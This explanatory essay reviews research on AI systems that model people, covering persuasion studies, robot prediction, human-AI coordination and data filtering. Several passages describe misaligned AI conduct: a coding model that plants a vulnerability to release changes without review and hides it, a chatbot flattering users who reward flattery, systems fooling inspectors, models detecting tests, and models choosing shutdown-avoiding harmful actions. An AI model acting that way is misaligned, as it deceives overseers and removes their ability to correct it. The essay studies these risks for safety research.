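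One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and that share rose to 60%. Rare openings are only part of the explanation, though. If the covert campaign had no effect on the people it never reached, its average effect on the rest was about 0.034 / 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot could also mention the subject only in passing, at most once a session, so it had little room for the volume of claims that made the AI persuasive in the other study.

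The comparison probably overstates the long-term power of open persuasion. Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the real world, where there is no evidence of it. In elections, one reason may be that few people want to discuss a policy with a chatbot, as the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests. A chatbot that kept raising the subject would annoy them or arouse suspicion.

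When someone reviewing an AI system's work asks for an explanation, the system gets an immediate chance to argue for that work. A coding assistant, for example, can make claims about its patch much faster than the reviewer can check them. Its influence also needs to last only until the reviewer approves the patch, so the fact that persuasion fades over months offers little protection.

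## Detecting and limiting errors in a human model

Designers cannot remove every error from a human model, so researchers also look for ways to detect errors early and limit the damage. One way is to treat β, which normally measures how reliably a person picks better options, as a measure of how far to trust the model. If a person keeps taking actions to which the model assigns low probability, the system lowers β and makes less certain predictions.

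### Lowering confidence when a person acts unexpectedly

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. The drone predicts the person's path using a model that includes some of their possible destinations and a preference for short routes. The model leaves out other things that can affect the route, such as a coffee spill on the floor.

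Suppose the person can step ahead, left or right, and a step to either side makes the trip a metre longer. The drone considers two values of β. At β = 3, the Boltzmann formula gives a 91% chance of a step ahead and 4.5% for each side. At β = 0, each direction has a one-in-three chance. The drone initially assigns a 90% probability to β = 3, so its predicted probability of a sidestep is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.67, or about 15%.

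The person then steps left. By Bayes' rule, the drone multiplies its belief in each value of β by the chance which that value gave to a left step:

- β = 3: 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.041
- β = 0: 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.033

Dividing each result by their sum gives new probabilities of 55% and 45%. The chance of another sidestep is now 35%, and a second step to the left raises it to 58%. The drone rejects any path with an estimated collision risk above 1%, so as its predictions spread over more of the room, it changes course to give the person more space. If the person goes back to walking straight ahead, the drone's confidence in its model recovers.

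Fisac and colleagues used only about ten values of β because the drone has to update its beliefs extremely fast. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) addresses the same need for speed.

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that adjusted β. They compared it with drones whose β was fixed at 10 (very confident) or 0.05 (very doubtful). All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a known destination. When people walked around a spill, the drone that adjusted β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. Surprisingly, the doubtful drone was no safer, possibly because a prediction spread over the whole room gives each spot too low a probability to look dangerous.

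The method assumes that people don't react to the drone. It also judges a path by its single riskiest moment, which understates the total risk, and relies on frequent replanning to make up for this. A more serious problem for oversight is that β falls only when predictions fail. The short-sighted reviewer who picks quick patches 88% of the time does exactly what the assistant's model predicts, so the assistant would stay confident while being wrong about what the reviewer wants.

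### Corrections the system cannot explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from predicting people to learning what they want. In the paper, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and a person can push the arm to correct it. Earlier methods assumed that every push concerned something on the robot's list of things people care about. Suppose the list contains only the cup's height above the table, and the person twists the cup upright. If the twist also lowers the arm slightly, a robot using these methods will conclude that the person wants the cup lower.

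Bobu and colleagues had the robot calculate the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. If the actual push took much more effort, the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot uses the excess effort to estimate the probability, p, that the correction concerns a feature it knows about. It bases this estimate on recordings of people whom the researchers had told what to correct. It then learns roughly in proportion to p. If a push would normally change the weight on height by 0.4 and p is 0.1, the weight changes by only about 0.04.

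Twelve people then corrected the robot with and without this method. The method significantly reduced the robot's errors when the corrections concerned something missing from its list, but made no significant difference when they concerned something already on it. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the method.

Learning less from a correction keeps the robot from drawing the wrong lesson, but the robot still doesn't know what the person wanted, so it will tilt the cup again next time. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification or, in some settings, dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing a correction seems dangerous when the person is an overseer, because the corrections a system can't explain include those about problems its designers forgot. A safer rule would be to obey the correction, draw no general lesson from it, and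 ask what it was for.

The method can also miss errors. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a feature missing from the robot's model. From one starting position, the robot correctly detected that its model could not explain their guidance. From another, some people's routes also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those people were trying to avoid the laptop.

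Low confidence can also be a false alarm. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor match for the goal, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify it clearly. Low confidence also doesn't show whether the list of goals is incomplete or the Boltzmann formula describes people's behaviour poorly.

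A longer list of possible goals makes errors harder to detect, because almost any single correction will fit at least one goal on the list. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a system with a more flexible model needs many varied corrections before it can tell that none of its explanations is right. Large neural networks can represent far more possible goals than this robot could, so their errors should be even harder to detect.

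### Training with a model fitted to people

Another remedy is to let a system practise with a realistic model of people before it works with real ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

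AI systems have become very good at competitive games through self-play, in which they train against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues explain why this success may not carry over to cooperation. In their examples, a player expects the other player to be perfect, but the other player makes a mistake. The first player then gets 7 points instead of the expected 3 in the competitive game, but only 1 instead of the expected 8 in the cooperative game.

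"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" describes an experiment with a cooperative cooking game. For each of five kitchens, researchers trained a network to imitate recorded games between people, then trained an agent to play with that network. Sixty people each played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. In one kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would move around the counter in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

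The advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. They also excluded games in which people did nothing or deliberately got in the agent's way, apparently to see how it would react. With those games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Overseers have good reason to test a system this way, so their behaviour might resemble that in the excluded games.

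A human model can also do harm if a system relies too heavily on its exact predictions. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that chose its moves by predicting exactly what its partner would do. The planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner. With a model fitted to different recordings of the same game, it often got stuck in a loop and earned few or no points.

### Varied partners instead of human data

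Carroll and colleagues considered whether their human model had helped mainly by exposing the agent to a wider range of situations. Later results suggest that variety does account for much of the benefit. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that they developed different habits, and saved a copy of each when it was untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of these copies. In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than one trained with a model fitted to human data, and participants preferred it.

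The table shows how much the less skilled partners mattered. It gives the average number of soups delivered per game with simulated partners.

| Partner in the test | Trained with partners at all three skill levels | Trained with fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to human games | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Mixed self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Human data could still be useful, because the comparison used a simple human model fitted to only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen. Strouse and colleagues themselves suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

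Simulated partners that differ in habits and skill can still leave an agent unprepared for real people if they all share the same preferences. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, applied the method of Strouse and colleagues to a kitchen that offered both onion and tomato soup. Onion soup took fewer moves, so every simulated partner learned to make only that. When the resulting agent met someone who wanted to make tomato soup, it put onions in their pot and ruined the soup. Yu and colleagues therefore gave their simulated partners randomly chosen preferences, such as a liking for tomatoes. Agents trained with these partners scored higher with real people, who also rated the agents as more helpful.

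Varying the kitchen also helps. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play in a huge number of computer-generated kitchens. In tests with 80 people, these agents scored higher than agents trained with varied partners in one kitchen, but lower than E3T, the best existing method, which had practised in the test kitchens. But people preferred the agents trained across kitchens, which the scores alone would not have shown. These agents collided with people least and adapted to them most, which may have lowered their scores when a person's strategy was poor.

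*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the agent's partners and the game's kitchens. The agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the game, which requires anticipating the partner. When paired with 73 people in kitchens it had never seen, it scored higher than all the comparison methods.

### Several models, groups and individuals

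A pool of simulated partners amounts to a set of human models, any of which might describe the next person. A system can also keep several models while it is in use and be cautious when they disagree. For example, suppose an assistant has three models of a reviewer, each based on different assumptions, and uses them to estimate how much the reviewer would value two patches:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
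|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Patch B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |

An assistant that ranks patches by their average estimate picks patch A, while one that ranks them by their lowest estimate picks patch B. Ranking by the lowest estimate is useful because an assistant searching through many patches will tend to find those that some model overrates. But one absurd model is then enough to make the assistant reject a good patch. The rule also offers no protection against an error that all the models share. If all three learned from reviewers who saw only a clean log, they will all rate a hidden failure as a success.

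People may also disagree with one another, in which case the models should describe different reviewers rather than be alternative descriptions of the same one. If most reviewers want a short summary of each patch but some need a full list of changes to catch errors, a single model will serve the second group badly. Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this but leaves much less data for each model. Suppose 100 reviewers have each made 50 decisions, and about half were approvals. All 5,000 decisions together give the approval rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3 for a group of 20 reviewers and 14 for a single reviewer. A reasonable compromise is to start from the group's average and rely more on the individual's own decisions as they accumulate.

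The system then has to work out which group a new person belongs to, and may get this wrong. The agent built by Zhang and colleagues learned to estimate its partner's skill internally only by watching them play. A similar estimate could help a coding assistant explain more to a novice reviewer. An assistant that pursues approval could instead use it to decide which reviewers it can mislead, as did the chatbot that learned to flatter only the users who rewarded flattery.

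### Letting people correct the model

People can correct a system's model of them if the system displays it, as the helicopter's illuminated buttons and the chatbot dashboard did. Pilots found the buttons useful, and some chatbot users changed the dashboard's settings. But the pilots flew simulated missions and the chatbot users took part in a short experiment, so these studies don't show whether people would keep checking such a display for months.

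A display also helps only with errors that people can recognise. A pilot knows whether they are attacking or flying past, but the short-sighted reviewer might see "prefers quick patches", think of their recent choices, and confirm it. Showing what the system would do based on the inference, such as "I will postpone fixes that take a week", would be more useful because the reviewer is more likely to object to that.

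The privacy risk depends on what the system infers and who can see it. Strouse and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both mention privacy as a reason to avoid collecting human data for training, but a system that adapts to individuals has to collect some. If the system infers that a reviewer misses errors late in the day, it has to state that inference in words so the reviewer can correct it, and the reviewer's employer might want to read it too. Deleting the profile after each session would limit this risk, but the reviewer would have to repeat the same corrections in the next one.

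### A test regime for human models

None of these remedies shows that a particular human model is good enough to rely on. Engineers' methods for validating models of pilots suggest how to test this. For example, a company's coding assistant might predict how 1,000 reviewers will respond to its patches.

Before testing, the company should stop changing the model, record its predictions for new conditions, and decide how large an error would count as failure. These conditions might include patches three times as long as usual, an unfamiliar programming language, or several warnings at once, a case Boeing did not test. Such tests can expose a complete failure, as when Jha and colleagues tested agents trained in a single kitchen on 100 new kitchens and two established methods scored zero in every one.

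The final test should use real reviewers. Simulated ones help narrow down the options, which is how Strouse and colleagues chose the agents for their study with people. But in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study of the game Overcooked with 40 participants, human-AI teams generally scored lower than teams of two AIs because the participants' experience of the game varied.

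The company should then report results for each person as well as on average. If the model is right 95% of the time for 900 reviewers and 55% of the time for the other 100, its overall accuracy is 91%, which looks fine. Grouping reviewers by experience, native language or working hours may reveal who the 100 are. But small groups can look bad by chance. If the model were 91% accurate for everyone and the company tested 30 groups with 25 predictions each, at least one group would probably score 80% or lower. The company should therefore test the lowest-scoring groups again with new data before concluding that the model is less accurate for them.

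A model can also predict approval accurately when reviewers aren't getting what they want. The company could take a sample of patches, check months later whether the invoices were right, and compare the results with the original approvals. This would expose mistaken approvals by reviewers who were short-sighted or saw only part of the result.

Finally, the company has to repeat the tests after reviewers have worked with the assistant for a while, because the assistant may have changed how they review. It could slip some patches with known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 80% in January and 50% in June. A model fitted in January will overestimate how careful they are in June. Refitting it would make its predictions accurate again, but would also hide that oversight has become weaker. The company therefore needs to compare the June catch rate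 with the January rate, and ideally with the rate for reviewers who have not used the assistant.

AI developers already do some work to detect and limit these errors. OpenAI says it tried its 2025 GPT-4o update on real users before launch, but did not require a test for sycophancy. Cursor reported in 2026 that it retrains its coding agent on live users' responses so often that the data rarely goes out of date.

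Testing for differences between users seems less developed. The results Cursor published in 2025 for its autocomplete model were averages, which don't show whether some programmers were worse off. Frequent retraining on live responses also can't replace the test with planted faults. Users may accept more of an assistant's code because it has improved or because they have stopped checking it, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show which.

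## The case for and against building systems that model people

Another response to the risks of human models is to build systems without them. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, called for more work on this in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. They argue that knowledge of people makes a system's work harder to check and its faults more dangerous.

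### Why approval becomes weaker evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine developers who want an AI system to design a city's transport network but are not sure they have made it safe. They run it on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger ones, and people inspect the results. The designs look sensible and come with supporting figures and arguments. If the system knows only about transport, a design that looks good is probably good, but a system that also knows what convinces people could use that knowledge to make a design look good whether or not it is.

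Suppose 20% of the system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 95% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved design is good is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 70%

Now suppose the system has learned which features inspectors like and adds them to its bad designs, so that inspectors approve 60% of those designs. The chance that an approved design is good falls to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48), or 28%. Inspectors now approve 67% of all designs instead of 27%, although the designs are no better. If inspectors approved 95% of bad designs, the same rate as for good ones, approval would give no evidence that a design was good.

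Kumar and Garrabrant compare a system that models its inspectors to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They concede that a system that knows nothing about people can still produce designs that fool the inspectors. Developers who reject a design will change the system and try again, which favours versions that happen to fool the inspectors. But this selection happens only when developers revise the system, while a system that models people can select for fooling the inspectors every time it compares two designs.

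### Why bugs become more dangerous

Developers with a sound theory of safety can still make mistakes in the code. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that these mistakes are more likely to lead to the worst outcomes if the system models human preferences. With a reversed sign, such a system could pursue what people want least, whereas a puzzle-solving program would be bad at puzzles.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that OpenAI researchers introduced while training a language model on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty for straying from ordinary language, and the two reversals together kept the text fluent. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when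 the prompt was innocent. A random fault would have been very unlikely to produce this result. But the researchers could fix the bug, and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubts that anyone would build a powerful system whose objective nobody could correct.

Knowledge of people also helps a faulty system manipulate them, as happened with the chatbot that learned which users would reward flattery. This worry applies to systems that can plan, unlike Copilot's filter, which also modeled people but could only hide a suggestion.

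The essay's other arguments are more speculative. If an AI system cares about human values, outsiders could threaten those values to extort concessions from it. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. And a system that predicts goal-directed beings might develop goal-directed parts of its own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds little risk.

### What a system loses by not knowing people

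Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of the case for modeling people. It is unclear how a system that can prove theorems but has no model of what people want would make the future better. Someone would have to turn vague wishes into exact tasks, which tend to leave out things people care about. Even technical problems can carry information about people, since a transport network exists to serve them and a puzzle contains traces of its designer. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to get good performance.

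Shah developed these objections in written comments and in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant. In the comments, he measures what a system knows about people's wishes in bits. Each bit halves the range of things the system might do, so ten bits leave about one possibility in a thousand. A very useful system needs a great many bits, and Shah argues that a system with that many understands people well enough to raise all the essay's concerns.

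In the conversation, Shah said that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. People could train a physics system without teaching it much about themselves, but a sales system has to understand customers. Garrabrant replied that safety researchers usually want people to judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers, and that such judgments reveal more about the judge. Shah agreed and guessed, using numbers he admitted were invented, that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales system only 1% more.

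Overseers who check how a system reasons therefore teach it about themselves, but if they check only its results, it may develop ways of thinking that nobody understands. Shah expects oversight to be worth the risk, while Garrabrant doubts that people could recognise manipulative thinking. Garrabrant thought that 20 years of work might allow people to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about humans, but saw no hope of separating its honest thoughts about humans from its manipulative ones. By 2021 this had become his main reason for avoiding human models, because overseers might at least be able to enforce a ban on all thinking about people.

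Shah also expected a system's ignorance of people to protect them only up to a point. A system somewhat better than humans at science could not easily deceive people it knew nothing about. A far more capable one might want more resources, find that people control those resources, and quickly learn about people, and nobody would have trained it to help them. Garrabrant agreed that avoiding models of people could only be a temporary approach. Neither thought it likely to work, and Shah rated it more than a hundred times less likely to succeed than approaches that use human oversight. Garrabrant still wanted researchers to explore it because no other plan satisfied him.

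Shah thinks that losing some independence in audits matters much less than building a better system in the first place. In the transport example, if inspectors approve 60% of bad designs, the system would have to raise the share of good designs from 20% to 60% before an approved design is again 70% likely to be good. Knowing how passengers travel might improve the designs that much, but knowing what inspectors overlook would not, so it matters which people the system knows about.

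### Knowing what people want without pursuing it

Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has described both the promise and the danger of human models. In a 2023 talk, Dragan concluded that better human models would probably lead to better learned rewards, if roughly the same condition holds as in the theorem linking error in the human model to error in the learned reward. Progress had been slow for years, but Dragan hoped that large models' understanding of human behaviour would help.

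In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a house of cards because it did not know that anyone valued it. Google's Gemini model does recognise this when asked. Such knowledge can prevent harm, and a system without a human model would lack it. Dragan's main concern is now a system that knows what people want but has a different objective.

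Dragan's example is a coding model that has learned to get as many code changes as possible into use. Once it has permission to run experiments without review, its best move is to plant a vulnerability that lets it release later changes without oversight. Because it can predict that people would object, it has a reason to hide what it is doing. A model that mistakenly predicted that people wanted endless code changes would not hide them, and people could correct it. On this point Dragan's argument supports Kumar and Garrabrant, since a misaligned system is easier to catch if it can't detect its own misalignment.

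An obvious solution, which Dragan considers promising but not yet reliable, is to ask the model what people want and train it to pursue that. In one test, a model had to say whether it would make people falsely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It answered no when it also had to explain its answer, and yes when it didn't.

The two talks are compatible because the first assumes that developers derive the system's objective from its model of humans, while the second concerns a system whose objective comes from elsewhere.

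### Systems that learned from human text

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a computer-generated world to learn much less about people than one trained on human text and video. Developers have mostly trained on human text, and the resulting models can often detect when they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that manipulating a model's internal representation of being tested changes whether it complies with harmful requests.

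Narrow scientific systems are the clearest exception. Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and Garrabrant mentioned programs that learn the board game Go by playing against themselves. But general models now do scientific work too. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) reports that in September of that year Anthropic announced a molecular biology discovery made by a system of 950 Claude agents.

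Even a model specialised for science may begin as a general one. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a model the company made by training the language model GLM-5.3-Flash on research tasks written by physicists. The model scored 7.1 on the FrontierPhysics benchmark, compared with 33.3 for Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2. This suggests that a laboratory seeking the most capable scientific assistant will probably choose one that has learned a great deal about people, although the two models differ in too many ways to show that specialisation hurts performance.

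### Removing knowledge about evaluators

A more modest option is to let a system learn about people in general but not about how its developers check it. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* (Millidge, 2023) proposes removing safety research from training text so that a system cannot accurately predict its developers' countermeasures. Some authors already mark their posts so that developers can exclude them, but this relies on each author choosing to do so.

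Experiments on other topics suggest that filtering training data can work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted learning this material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on it, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. One reason may be that "unlearning" applied after training can suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) also filtered out information about weapons, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to chance, fell by 33%, while the model kept its useful abilities.

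Filtering can also be very precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed words and word fragments about medicine instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model could match the medical ability of their largest filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, so a model doesn't always need to know a subject well to handle it safely.

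Knowledge about evaluators would be harder to remove completely. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. The workings of a particular monitoring system are precise facts. General knowledge, such as that tired reviewers miss errors or that confident writing persuades, is implicit in so much text that no filter could remove it. Their filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. A coding agent that can search the web or read its company's monitoring code could therefore learn about its evaluators after training.

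Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a much broader filter that removed most discussion of AI from the training text. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would serve its own interests, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often models chose the harmful action before any safety training.

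| Training text | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus invented examples of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped much more than filtering. The researchers invented examples only for situations like those in the article scenarios, but the effect was just as clear in the textbook scenarios. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because those accounts could help a model work out when people are watching. However, the models were small and answered two-option questions, and none of these filtering experiments tested whether filtering makes a model worse at predicting its evaluators.

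Millidge acknowledges that filtering safety research out of a model's training data will make the model less useful for doing that research, and some developers' safety plans depend on such help. Developers already filter training data for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data. Removing personal data protects individuals' privacy, but the model can still learn how people in general make judgments.

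### Checks that do not depend on approval

The audit argument applies only if the system's knowledge of people can influence the verdict. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive the accompanying text is. In the transport example, such a check would still approve 10% of bad designs even if the system knew everything about the inspectors. Developers can also use such checks with models trained on human text, so they may be the most practical part of the proposal today.

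Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that in mathematics and program search, checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing. Systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore made progress on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so someone has to judge which ideas are worth testing.

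*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued likely truth above novelty. A reward model trained on their ratings matched their tastes up to 27% better than leading models did. An assistant trained to score well on that reward model would presumably learn to propose what scientists already believe, so their approval would be weaker evidence that an idea was right.

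Systems that know a lot about people can still help with independent checks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which AI agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Most of the studies were experiments on fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. Most questions in biology or public policy can't be checked that way.

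People also have to decide what to check. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the right theorem to prove. Running the online shop's invoicing software on the night the clocks change would expose the faulty patch whatever the reviewer thought of it, but someone would have to think of testing that night.
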